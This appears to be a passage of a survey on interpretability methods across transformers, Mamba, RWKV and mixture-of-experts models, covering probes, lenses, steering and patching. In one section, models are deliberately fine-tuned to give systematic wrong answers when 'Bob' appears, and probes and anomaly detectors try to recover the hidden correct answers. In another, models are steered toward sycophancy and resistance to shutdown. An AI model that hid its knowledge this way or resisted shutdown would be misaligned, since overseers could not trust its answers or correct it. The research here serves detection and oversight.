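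### Choosing what to probe

A linear probe takes an activation vector h and computes a probability for each label,

p = softmax(Wh + b),

where W has one row of weights per label and b has one constant per label. Training changes W and b but leaves the network as it is. With 45 labels and a vector of 1,000 numbers, the probe has 45,000 weights. A vector twice as wide doubles that number, which gives the probe more chances to fit accidental patterns in its training examples.

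The architecture determines which activations can serve as the probe's input, h. In a convolutional network, researchers usually average each feature map so that the probe gets one number per channel. Early layers tend to have fewer channels, so their probes get fewer inputs. A vision transformer has the same width in every layer, but the researcher must choose between the class token, a single patch token and an average over tokens. In a language model, the researcher must choose a position in the text. A recurrent model also has a state, which in Mamba is a matrix that the researcher must flatten or average before probing.

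Probing one token at a time can miss information elsewhere in the sequence. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used activations from DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model that reasons at length before answering, to predict its final answers to multiple-choice questions. A linear probe on single tokens was right 31.85% of the time, while a probe that learned how much weight to give each token was right 87.98% of the time. The second probe is also more flexible, but it reached only 28.24% with random labels, so flexibility alone doesn't explain its success.

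### Control tasks

Even a high score is hard to interpret, because a probe learns from labels and may pick up the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check for this. They trained probes on ELMo, a recurrent language model, to label each word of a text with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random part of speech and used it for every occurrence, so "dog" might always count as a verb. A probe can learn these labels only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. They defined

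selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's 0.1-point advantage on the real task may therefore come from its greater ability to memorize.

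Accuracy and selectivity also ranked two layers of ELMo differently. Linear probes scored 97.2% on the first layer and 96.6% on the second, but selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes the identity of each word easier to read, which helps with parts of speech because most words usually have the same one. Likewise, a network that keeps word identity more accessible than another can score higher on a grammatical property without representing grammar any better.

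Selectivity relies on the assumption that the activations can't encode the control task's random labels, so any success on that task must come from the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. Each word's random tag still depends on the word, and the activations contain the word. A low selectivity score could therefore mean that the probe is too flexible or that the network keeps word identity easy to read.

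A control also has to preserve any shortcut the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether patching in a hidden state from the model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. The control therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position. Performance was measured by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The real probes beat the controls by an average of 0.284 on Llama and 0.263 on Qwen, so they detected more than position on both models.

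### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

The best-known layer-by-layer comparison is by Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* They trained linear probes to classify ImageNet pictures from the activations of ResNets and vision transformers, using ten labelled images per class. All the networks in this comparison were pretrained on JFT-300M, a Google collection of about 300 million images. In the middle layers, probes on the larger transformers were much more accurate than probes on the ResNets.

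Width is probably not the main cause of this difference. ResNets have fewer channels in their early layers, so Raghu and colleagues compensated by dividing the early maps into patches and giving the probe the separate values in each patch. This brought the number of inputs close to that of the last block, but it helped only slightly.

The high probe accuracy in a large transformer's middle layers depends on its training data as well as its architecture. Large vision transformers trained only on ImageNet scored up to about 30 percentage points lower than the same designs trained on JFT-300M.

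It is also unclear which layers to compare. Raghu and colleagues measured how similarly pairs of layers represent the same images, and found that the lower half of a ResNet's layers resembled roughly the lowest quarter of a vision transformer's. If a researcher probes both networks halfway through, the transformer may be at a later stage of processing, which would partly explain its higher score.

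What each token contains depends on which tokens the model uses for classification. Raghu and colleagues trained two versions of ViT-B/32, one with a class token and one that averages all its tokens at the end, as ResNet does. They probed individual tokens for the image's label. In the late layers, probes on single tokens did well in the averaging version and in ResNet-50 but poorly in the class-token version. In the last layer of the averaging version, one token was about as informative as all of them pooled.

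Averaging gives every token a direct influence on the prediction, so training can push each one to carry information about the whole image. In the class-token version, late patch tokens stayed closer to the content of their own patches. A probe for what the image shows would therefore work better on the averaging version, while a probe for what is at a particular spot would probably work better on the class-token version. The two versions have nearly the same architecture apart from the readout.

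The class token is a poor place to probe early in a vision transformer. Raghu and colleagues found that in the first half of the network, the class token changes little from layer to layer while the patch tokens change a lot, and that this pattern reverses in the second half. Ghiasi and colleagues found that the class token gathers information about the whole image mostly in the last layer. A researcher who probes only the class token halfway through the network could wrongly conclude that it hasn't yet detected an object that the patch tokens already represent.

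The two studies got different results for the final patch tokens. Raghu and colleagues found that these tokens classified images poorly in a network with a class token, whereas Ghiasi and colleagues found that a single one was usually enough to classify the image. Ghiasi and colleagues used a classifier that had learned from the full training set, while Raghu and colleagues trained probes on ten images per class. The networks were also trained differently, and neither study separates the possible effects of these two differences.

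Vision transformers differ in their readout, so researchers need to check it before choosing which token to probe. *Maximizing the Position Embedding for Vision Transformers with Global Average Pooling* (2025) lists CeiT and T2T-ViT as using a class token and CPVT, like Swin, as averaging its tokens.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

In a language model, a researcher can read a prediction from a middle layer without training a probe. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, takes W_U, the matrix that produces the model's final token scores, and applies it to an earlier vector:

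LogitLens(h_ℓ) = LayerNorm(h_ℓ) W_U.

The logit lens reads a prediction from an intermediate layer by skipping the remaining layers. It works fairly well on GPT-2, where the predictions gradually approach the final answer. But *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) shows that it fails on several other transformers. In the paper's example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no sensible predictions before layer 21. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the token the model had just read, rather than a plausible next one. All these models are decoder-only transformers, so their general architecture is not enough to predict whether the lens will work.

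One cause is that the lens leaves out what the remaining layers may add on average. Suppose a middle layer holds (3, 0) and later layers always add (0, 5). The final vector is (3, 5), but the lens reads (3, 0) and gives too little weight to every token that depends on the second number. Adding (0, 5) before reading the vector would fix this. The model may also represent the same information along different directions in different layers, which adding a constant vector can't correct. A few dimensions can also have very large values in some layers and not others.

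Belrose and colleagues compared the lens's average token probabilities with those of the model's final output. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by around 4 to 5 bits in most layers. For comparison, the final outputs of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differed by 0.0068 bits.

Their solution, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer:

TunedLens(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ).

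The matrix A_ℓ converts the layer's directions into those the output step uses, and b_ℓ adds the missing constant. Training adjusts both so that the lens matches the model's own final predictions. It never uses the correct next token, which reduces the pressure on the lens to learn things the model hasn't learned. On the models tested, the lens had much lower perplexity, a measure of prediction error, than the logit lens. Removing the directions that most affected the lens also tended to change the model's output more than usual.

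Barez and colleagues point out that training the lens to match the final output may hide intermediate steps, since a lens can do well by predicting the answer directly. They describe a 2026 alternative, the Jacobian lens, which replaces the learned correction with the average effect that a small change in the layer's vector has on the final vectors. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through the network.

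### The 2024 study of Mamba and RWKV

Both lenses need a model in which each layer normalizes its input and adds its result to a running vector. Mamba and RWKV also do this, so *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tried the tuned lens on them, along with steering and probes for knowledge that a model does not reveal in its answers.

Researchers trained tuned lenses on three sizes of Mamba and on RWKV-v4 and compared them with lenses for Pythia, a transformer. All the models were trained on the same text dataset, the Pile. As on transformers, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer and improved steadily with depth. However, its perplexity was higher on Mamba than on the other models at the same relative depth.

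In Mamba's early layers, the lenses mostly returned the input token. Paulo and colleagues attribute this to Mamba using one matrix both to turn tokens into vectors and to turn vectors back into token scores. That may contribute, but it isn't enough to cause the problem, because GPT-2 also uses one matrix for both and the logit lens works fairly well on it. Sharing the matrix is also a design choice unrelated to recurrence.

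Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations. Paulo and colleagues used pairs of multiple-choice answers, one showing a behaviour and one not, and computed

v = average of h with the behaviour − average of h without it.

They then added a multiple of v to the residual stream and tested seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and resistance to being shut down or changed. Adding it at the middle layers had the strongest effect on every model. For models of about 3 billion parameters, the largest change in the probability of a behaviour was 0.15 on Mamba and 0.20 on BTLM, a transformer trained on the same text collection. At 7 billion parameters, RWKV-v5 responded less than Llama 2 on some behaviours but more consistently, while Llama 2's response sometimes reversed as the multiple grew.

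These effect sizes allow only a rough comparison. Paulo and colleagues reported the strongest effect at any layer and did not scale the steering vectors to a common length, so the same multiplier could steer one model more strongly than another. Llama 2 and RWKV-v5 were also trained differently.

A recurrent model can be steered through its recurrent state as well as its residual stream. Paulo and colleagues steered both Mamba and RWKV by computing the same kind of difference from the recurrent states and adding it to the state. Steering both the state and the residual stream usually worked slightly better than steering one, but the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the two. They suggest that steering the residual stream already changes the state. Because the model carries its state forward, a single change can also affect a whole reply. In one example, they subtracted the state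 for "Write in English" from the state for "Use French", added half the difference just before RWKV's reply, and got a French story about dogs, though such examples don't show how often the method works.

Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Mamba and BTLM on eleven tasks to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". They trained probes on easy questions with Alice, then tested whether the probes could recover the correct answers to hard questions with Bob. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the tasks.

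| Probe | Mamba | BTLM (transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Difference in means | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Contrastive representation clustering | 0.71 | 0.68 |

The last two methods look for a true-or-false direction without using correct labels. The paper's summary gives BTLM a score of 0.52 for logistic regression on contrast pairs, but the results for the separate tasks average 0.71.

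Mamba scored slightly higher with every probe, but this is weak evidence that recurrent models are easier to probe. With ordinary logistic regression, nearly half of the gap comes from one task, multiplication, on which Mamba scored 0.83 and BTLM 0.48. On two other arithmetic tasks, the same probe scored close to chance on both models. The study also ran this test on only one pair of models.

Paulo and colleagues combined the probe outputs from all layers into a detector for unusual activations and tested whether it could tell Bob's prompts from Alice's without examples of Bob's. The detector worked slightly less well on Mamba (AUROC 0.76 to 0.82) than on BTLM (0.81 to 0.85).

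### Probing the recurrent state

The probes in that study read the residual stream, which Mamba shares with transformers. Results from Mamba's recurrent state are less consistent. Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, tested the smallest Mamba model, with 130 million parameters, on judging whether sentences are grammatical. They averaged the final state to one number per channel and trained a small neural network on the result. This probe classified all 1,043 test sentences as grammatical, although 322 were not. When they used the average of the model's token outputs instead, the probe had some success, and its answers had a correlation of 0.253 with the correct labels.

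According to the paper, the state vectors for different sentences point in almost exactly the same direction, which gives the probe a nearly constant input. But a probe on the same averaged state classified the sentiment of film reviews with 79.0% accuracy, compared with 84.4% for averaged token outputs. The tiny differences between the vectors are therefore still useful. Subtracting the average vector and rescaling each dimension would make these differences easier to learn from, as would keeping the whole state instead of averaging it.

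*S0 Tuning* (2026) got a better result from a newer kind of model, Qwen3.5, which combines ordinary attention with Gated DeltaNet. Gated DeltaNet is a recurrent layer that removes old content from its state before writing related new content. The researchers reduced each activation to 64 numbers and probed for task-relevant information on programming problems. The best probe on the recurrent state reached an AUROC of 0.93, and the best on the residual stream reached 0.90. The state clearly contained readable information, but the gap between the two scores could be chance because the test set, HumanEval, has only 164 problems.

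### Hybrid models

Researchers can compare recurrence and attention within a single hybrid network. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, trained seven small models on the same data with the same schedule. One used full attention in all 18 layers. The other six alternated full attention with a layer that needs less computation, either recurrent or limited to a window of recent tokens. They hid one of eight numbers in a text of 16,000 tokens, asked for it at the end, and trained a logistic regression probe to identify the number from the last token's vector. The table gives the probe's accuracy, with layers counted from zero.

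| Cheaper layer | Layer 10 | Best layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (full attention) | 95.3% | 95.3% (layer 10) | 74.9% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 63.8% | 77.5% (layer 13) | 55.6% |
| Lightning (linear attention) | 64.5% | 89.1% (layer 11) | 63.4% |
| Mamba-2 | 15.1% | 78.2% (layer 13) | 35.8% |
| Window of 128 tokens | 61.5% | 85.0% (layer 13) | 67.7% |
| Window of 512 tokens | 78.6% | 87.3% (layer 11) | 60.0% |
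| Window of 2,048 tokens | 66.2% | 72.8% (layer 11) | 45.5% |

In every hybrid, the probe was most accurate at a full-attention layer, and in the middle of the network its accuracy rose almost only at those layers. Qiao and colleagues conclude that full attention brings in most of the information from far back in the text. The probe couldn't establish this alone because it read the token's vector and not the recurrent state, so they also tested the hybrids with one type of layer at a time limited to about 2,000 tokens. Limiting full attention made the hybrids much worse at predicting long texts, while limiting the other layers had little effect.

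The full-attention model had the highest probe score but was not the best at using the information. On eight standard tests of finding hidden facts in long texts, it averaged 36%, while the hybrid with a 128-token window averaged 50%. Both models matched those in the table in size and amount of training. Probe scores also depend on the type of probe. At layer 10 of the full-attention model, logistic regression reached 95.3%, but a random forest reached only 18.4%.

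These models have about 200 million parameters, and larger hybrids often use less full attention. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, has three Gated DeltaNet layers for each full-attention layer, according to *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026). Researchers probing such a model should test the layers just before and after full attention, because probes at evenly spaced layers could miss the changes there.

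### Why probes carry over and what they leave out

Probes are the most portable of the three groups of methods, at least when each model gets a new probe. Unlike attention rollout or Network Dissection, a probe needs only a vector and labels. In a mixture of experts, it can read the residual stream after the model has combined the experts' results, without needing information about the routing.

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) argues that architectural constraints explain why linear readouts succeed in complicated networks. One plausible constraint is that later components, including both recurrent and attention layers, read the residual stream through matrices, which favors storing information in a form that a matrix can extract.

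The main objection is that probes carry over between architectures because they reveal less. They show that a label can be predicted from the activations, not why the network gave its answer. For example, *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) derived steering directions from probes for five traits in a hybrid mixture-of-experts model, but found that the directions acted along one axis, agency. Barez and colleagues describe probes as efficient and relatively robust but coarse.

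The usual test of whether the model uses the information, which removes the probe's direction w, is harder to carry over. The altered activation is

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w.

Removing the probe direction w = (1, 0) from the activation h = (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). The same removal can test different things in different architectures. Any model may keep a second copy of the information elsewhere, but a recurrent model may also keep one in its state, and in a mixture of experts the removal may change the routing.

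Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, designed a test specifically for Mamba. They gave two Mamba-2 models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, a name to look for and then a long phone book. In principle, the models could ignore every other entry, so the limited size of the state shouldn't matter much. They still often failed. A Mamba layer updates its state s at each token by

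s_t = exp(Δ_t A) s_{t−1} + Δ_t B_t x_t,

where x_t is the token's vector and A and B_t control forgetting and writing. The gate Δ_t sets the balance. A large value mostly replaces the old state with the new token, while a small value preserves the old state.

Linear probes on the token vectors could tell the right entry from the others, but their accuracy took nearly 10 layers to level off. Probes on the gates could do so only several layers later. By then, the model had passed many of the layers where it needed to store the number. When Yarden and colleagues marked the right entry with a flag, the token vectors showed the difference within one or two layers, and retrieval improved sharply. Copying the gate values for the number's ten digits from the flagged run into the unflagged one raised retrieval accuracy almost to the flagged level. Probing only the token vectors would have shown that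 the model could identify the right entry, but not why it gave the wrong number.

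## Do attribution and patching work the same way inside different language models?

Activation patching, which replaces one internal activation and measures how the output changes, works on transformers, recurrent models and mixtures of experts. It finds facts in similar places in Mamba and a transformer of about the same size. How well faster approximations of patching and methods that read attention weights work depends more on the model. Results also vary widely among ordinary transformers, so a difference between a transformer and another architecture may not be caused by the architecture.

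### Swapping one activation

Patching needs two inputs that differ in a controlled way, such as "Michael Jordan professionally played" and "Pelé professionally played". The researcher runs the model on both and saves the activations. The researcher then runs it on the first prompt again, with one activation replaced by its value from the second. If n is the component, x and x′ are the two prompts, and M is a measure of the output, such as the score for "basketball" minus the score for "soccer", then

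effect(n) = M(x, with n set to its value on x′) − M(x).

Yarden and colleagues used this kind of experiment when they copied Mamba-2's gate values from one run into another.

Every component needs its own run, which soon becomes too expensive. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion units to test in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind language model. Attribution patching is a cheaper approximation that uses the gradient:

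estimate(n) = (n(x′) − n(x)) · ∂M/∂n.

Two forward runs and one backward run are enough to estimate the effect of patching each component. The estimate assumes that the output changes at a constant rate between the old activation and the new one.

Attention often violates this assumption. Suppose a head attends to two tokens, and the output is the weight on the first. If the first token's raw score is 6 higher, the softmax gives it a weight of 0.998. A patch that removes the difference lowers the weight to 0.5, a change of −0.498. But the softmax has a slope of only about 0.0025 at a difference of 6, so the estimate is −6 × 0.0025 = −0.015, about a thirtieth of the true effect. If the patch instead raises the difference from 0 to 6, the starting slope is 0.25 and the estimate is +1.5, three times too large.

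In Pythia-12B, Kramár and colleagues found many important queries and keys (the vectors whose products give the raw attention scores) that the approximation had missed. They fix this by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. They also found components whose direct effect on the output nearly cancels their effect through later layers, so a small error in estimating either one can make a large total effect look small. To catch these components, they repeat the estimate, blocking the gradient through one layer at a time.

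Mamba has no softmax between tokens, so it can't fail in exactly this way, but its gates also have flat regions that could cause similar errors. Kramár and colleagues tested only decoder-only transformers.

### How much ordinary transformers differ

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compares the approximation with exact patching on five families of transformers. The table gives the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

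| Task | GPT-2 | Pythia-410M | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 18% | 22% | 15% | 17% | 20% |
| Recalling a fact | not reported | 69% | 42% | 52% | 53% |
| Continuing with a larger number | 44% | 36% | not reported | 7% | 20% |

For names and facts, the task matters more than the model. Part of the gap between those two tasks may come from the prompts, because the researchers swapped names in the name task and inserted random tokens in the other two. The number task has the widest spread between models, but the 7% for Gemma is doubtful because the paper also describes Gemma as incompatible with this task, since its tokenizer splits two-digit numbers.

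Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the way the rest of the network bends in response to the patch. If δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure, the largest missing term is

½ δᵀHδ.

The curvature of the patched unit's own activation function was almost unrelated to this quantity (r = 0.04). This is consistent with the softmax repair, because the units were inside the perceptrons and were patched just before their activation function, while Kramár and colleagues found many of their errors in queries and keys, which feed directly into a softmax.

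Adding the missing term lowered the error on GPT-2's name task from 18% to 12%. On Pythia-410M it raised the error from 22% to 47%, because the patch was too large for a single correction. Splitting the patch into five smaller steps reduced the error to 3% on GPT-2 and 18% on Pythia-410M. A correction that reduces error on one transformer can therefore increase it on another with nearly the same design, so users need to run some exact patches on each model to check it.

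The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced in *MIB*, evaluates whole circuits rather than single components. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that is meant to account for its behaviour on a task. To test a circuit C, the researchers replace everything outside it with activations from a second prompt and compute

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

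where m is the difference in score between two answers, N is the full model, and ∅ is the model with everything replaced. A perfect circuit has f = 1. The benchmark averages the distance from 1 over circuits of many sizes, so 0 is the best score. The table gives scores on a task in which the model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name.

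| Method | GPT-2 Small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Attribution patching in several steps | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

Exact patching is the best method on GPT-2, but on Qwen it does much worse than attribution patching, which approximates it. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. They used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow, and it tests connections one at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing many together. Attribution patching also treats connections separately, so the shortage of examples is the more likely cause.

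The information flow routes method keeps a connection if one component's output closely resembles the next component's input, and it involves no patching. It did better than random connections on GPT-2 but worse on Gemma and Llama. But it scored 0.22 on arithmetic in Llama, so its failure on Llama also depends on the task. The multi-step version of attribution patching was steady across the four models in the table, but its scores within Llama ranged from 0.00 on arithmetic to 0.22 on hard science questions.

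A second part of the benchmark tests whether methods can find where a model stores a concept. For the carried digit in two-digit addition, using labelled examples to search for directions averaged 54% on Llama, selected units averaged 47%, and sparse autoencoder features averaged 38%. On Gemma, the same three methods scored 31%, 33% and 32%. Gemma splits numbers into single digits and got only 65% of the additions right, so the carried digit may be harder to find there with any method.

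These four models are all decoder-only transformers, but they differ in size, training and tokenizer. The benchmark shows how much scores vary within one general design, but not why. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants in a follow-up competition improved circuit scores by combining methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions.

### Attention and relevance in Mamba

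Mamba stores no attention table, but its recurrence implies one. For a single channel, the layer computes

h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t x_t and y_t = C_t h_t,

where h_t is the state after token t, and A_t, B_t and C_t control what the layer keeps, writes and reads. Substituting each state into the next gives

y_t = Σ_{s≤t} α_{ts} x_s, with α_{ts} = C_t A_t A_{t−1} ⋯ A_{s+1} B_s.

Suppose B and C are always 1, the second token keeps half the state, and the third keeps a tenth. Then y₃ = 0.05x₁ + 0.1x₂ + x₃, and 0.05, 0.1 and 1 form the third row of an attention table. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024) uses this rewriting to apply attention-based heatmap methods to Mamba. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024) extends it to the convolution, activation function and gate around the recurrence.

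Unlike a transformer's attention weights, implicit attention weights can be negative and need not add up to one. Implicit attention also produces far more tables, because it has one per channel rather than one per head. A layer of Vision-Mamba-Tiny has 384 channels, while a layer of DeiT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, has three heads.

Relevance propagation needs new rules too. Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, start from gradient times input and identify three places where the relevance scores stop adding up to the output:

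- SiLU, Mamba's activation function, multiplies its input x by σ(x), which also depends on x. The new rule treats σ(x) as a constant.
- The selective recurrence multiplies the state and the input by A, B and C, which depend on the text. The rule treats all three as constants.
- A gate multiplies the recurrence's output by another function of the same input, which doubles the relevance. The rule halves it.

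Two deletion tests evaluated the resulting heatmaps. One removed the least relevant parts of the input first, the other removed the most relevant parts first, and the score was the difference between the areas under their curves. On a Vision Mamba model, MambaLRP scored 4.72, compared with 2.68 for a method that combines implicit attention with gradients, 2.43 for attention rollout, and −0.02 for gradient times input, which was no better than random. The selective recurrence is the main obstacle to attribution in this model, because leaving out its rule reduced MambaLRP's score to 0.14, while leaving out the gate rule reduced it only to 4.02 and leaving out the SiLU rule only to 4.62.

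A method's score can also change with model size alone, even within one architecture. When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used SmoothGrad to explain how Mamba models judged film reviews, it went from useful to worse than random as the models grew. It scored 1.38 on the model with 130 million parameters, −0.38 at 1.4 billion, and −0.68 at 2.8 billion.

MambaLRP treats A, B and C as constants, so if a token matters mainly because it makes the model keep or erase something else, the method assigns it no relevance for that effect. This could hide the failure that Yarden and colleagues found in Mamba-2's gates.

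### Locating and editing facts

Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, tested whether Mamba recalls facts in the same places as a transformer. They compared Mamba-2.8b with Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of about the same size trained on the same text collection. This controls for training better than most comparisons of the two designs do.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba" applied activation patching to 400 facts, swapping the subject of each prompt and then restoring one activation at a time from the original run. Restoring the residual stream had a strong effect at the subject's last token in early and middle layers, and at the prompt's last token in later layers. Earlier studies had found the same pattern in transformers.

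Transformers and Mamba differ in where the components inside each layer matter. In a transformer, the perceptrons matter mostly at the subject's last token, and attention matters mostly at the end of the prompt. In Mamba, no component has a strong effect only at the subject. The matrix that produces each layer's output, W_o, matters at both positions.

Editing facts also works in Mamba. Sharma and colleagues used ROME, a method developed for transformers that inserts a new fact by making a small change to one weight matrix. A successful edit makes the model prefer the new answer, even when the question is reworded, without changing its answers about similar subjects. ROME scored high when applied to any of three matrices in a range of Mamba's early and middle layers, and highest on W_o. However, earlier work on transformers had shown that the places patching identifies aren't always the best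 ones to edit, so successful editing is weak evidence about where a model stores a fact.

Attention knock-out, a transformer method, carried over only partly to Mamba. In a transformer, a researcher uses it to block the flow of information from one chosen token to another. Mamba's convolution mixes neighbouring tokens and then applies a nonlinear function, which makes a single link hard to isolate. Sharma and colleagues therefore had to block a token's information from reaching all later tokens at once, by replacing it with an average. The results resembled those from transformers, but they can't show which later token the information had to reach.

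In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report a much larger difference. They used implicit attention to find parts of Mamba-130M's activations that respond strongly to its gates. Disturbing those parts made the model much worse at completing facts, while a similar experiment on GPT-2 had little effect. They conclude that Mamba routes its knowledge through a bottleneck.

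The evidence for a narrow bottleneck is weak, because the selection included 668 of 768 parts. The 394% rise in perplexity reported in the paper is for only one of its nine kinds of fact, and the average across all nine is about 198%. The two models also learned from different text.

### More than one circuit for the same behaviour

Patching and ablation can show that a set of components matters, but another set may matter just as much. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) reports an example in Mamba-2, where the channels in each head share one gate. Some heads' gates respond strongly to boundary tokens, such as line breaks and the start-of-text marker.

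In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, Jiang and Zhang used different measures of this response to select two sets of 254 heads, which had only 13 heads in common. Silencing the first set raised the prediction loss on the tokens after the opening marker by 1.70 nats more than silencing random heads did, and silencing the second set raised it by 2.40 nats more. A rise of one nat means the probability of the right token falls to about 37% of its former value. A researcher who used only one measure could easily have concluded that its heads were the whole circuit.

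The 13 shared heads could still explain the effects of both sets, so Jiang and Zhang also silenced each set without them. They tested two model sizes on two kinds of prediction. In all four cases, silencing the remaining heads of at least one set had a larger effect than silencing random heads. This held for both sets only when the larger model predicted line breaks, where the effects were 6.58 and 1.68 nats. That result is good evidence for two separate sets, while the other three cases show only that the shared heads don't account for everything.

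Changing the gates of the first set of heads moved the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while silencing the heads' outputs moved it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. The gates can be used to find heads that matter, but most of those heads' effect on the loss comes through something other than the gates. This is compatible with the finding that gates control the retrieval of phone numbers, because Yarden and colleagues changed the gates on different tokens and in a different way.

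Jiang and Zhang suggest that sharing a gate across many channels forces each head in Mamba-2 to handle several kinds of boundary. The selected units matched the causal effect more cleanly in Pythia and in Mamba-1, where each channel has its own gate. But grouping Mamba-1's channels at random didn't reproduce Mamba-2's pattern, and the models also differ in head size, state size and training. Mamba-1 may also be less different from Mamba-2 than it appears, because silencing a set of its channels chosen only for strong gate activity destroyed its ability to find a hidden fact, just as silencing the boundary channels did.

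### Patching a mixture of experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, a patch in an earlier layer also changes the vector that the router uses to score the experts. If two experts score 2.0 and 1.9 and only one can run, a patch that lowers the first score by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1 can switch which expert runs, and the output then jumps. Attribution patching can't predict this jump because the gradient reflects only the experts that are already running. The correction by Zhang and Wang assumes that the output changes smoothly, which isn't true at the switch.

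In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) asked whether patching can trace a fact to one expert. They added noise to the subject of a prompt, which weakened the model's preference for the right answer. They then restored the combined output of one layer's experts from a run without noise, and next restored only a single expert's contribution. They chose the layer and the expert using 128 facts and tested them on 128 others.

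| Model | Experts per layer | Active per token | Effect of restoring all | Effect of restoring one | Advantage over other active experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 8 | 2 | 0.46 | 0.10 | −0.18 |

In Qwen3, one expert accounted for about half of the recovery, much more than any other active expert. In Mixtral, the chosen expert contributed less than the other active one. The pair that the router had selected produced more recovery than other pairs, so the effect came from the two experts together. Successfully patching a whole layer therefore doesn't show that one expert is responsible.

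Lu and colleagues treat the two models as separate case studies because the models differ in training, tokenizer and the facts that passed the selection, as well as in their experts. They mention Qwen3's larger number of small experts as a hypothesis for the different results. They also kept the patched layer's routing fixed when they isolated an expert's contribution, so the results don't show what would happen if the router could replace a missing expert.

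### Similar activations and different heads

Patching results would be more likely to carry over from one model to another if the models processed text in similar ways. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (May 2026), Usama and Chang compared language models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems. Their similarity measure runs from 0 to 1 and compares how two models arrange the same inputs relative to one another, so it works even when the models' vectors have different widths.

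Usama and Chang divided each model at its decision point, the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average similarity between models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that findings about how models process their input should carry over from one model to another, but findings about how they reason in later layers probably won't.

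Much of the early similarity may come from the shared transformer design. Untrained models with random weights had a similarity of 0.864, higher than the 0.612 for trained models in the same comparison, so training may make models less alike. The late divergence is also uncertain, because the paper elsewhere reports a similarity of 0.917 in deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 after the decision point.

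Information that models share may also have little effect on their answers. A probe trained to predict one model's correctness was right 66% of the time on another model, only slightly better than always guessing the more common outcome, which would be right 62.9% of the time. Removing the corresponding directions changed 1.5% to 5.5% of answers, depending on which problems Usama and Chang included.

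They also silenced attention heads one at a time in six models and recorded the largest share of answers that silencing any single head changed. In four models that they classify as using ordinary multi-head attention, the largest share was between 43% and 63%. In two models with grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values, it was 20%. They suggest that findings from older models with ordinary attention may not apply to newer ones.

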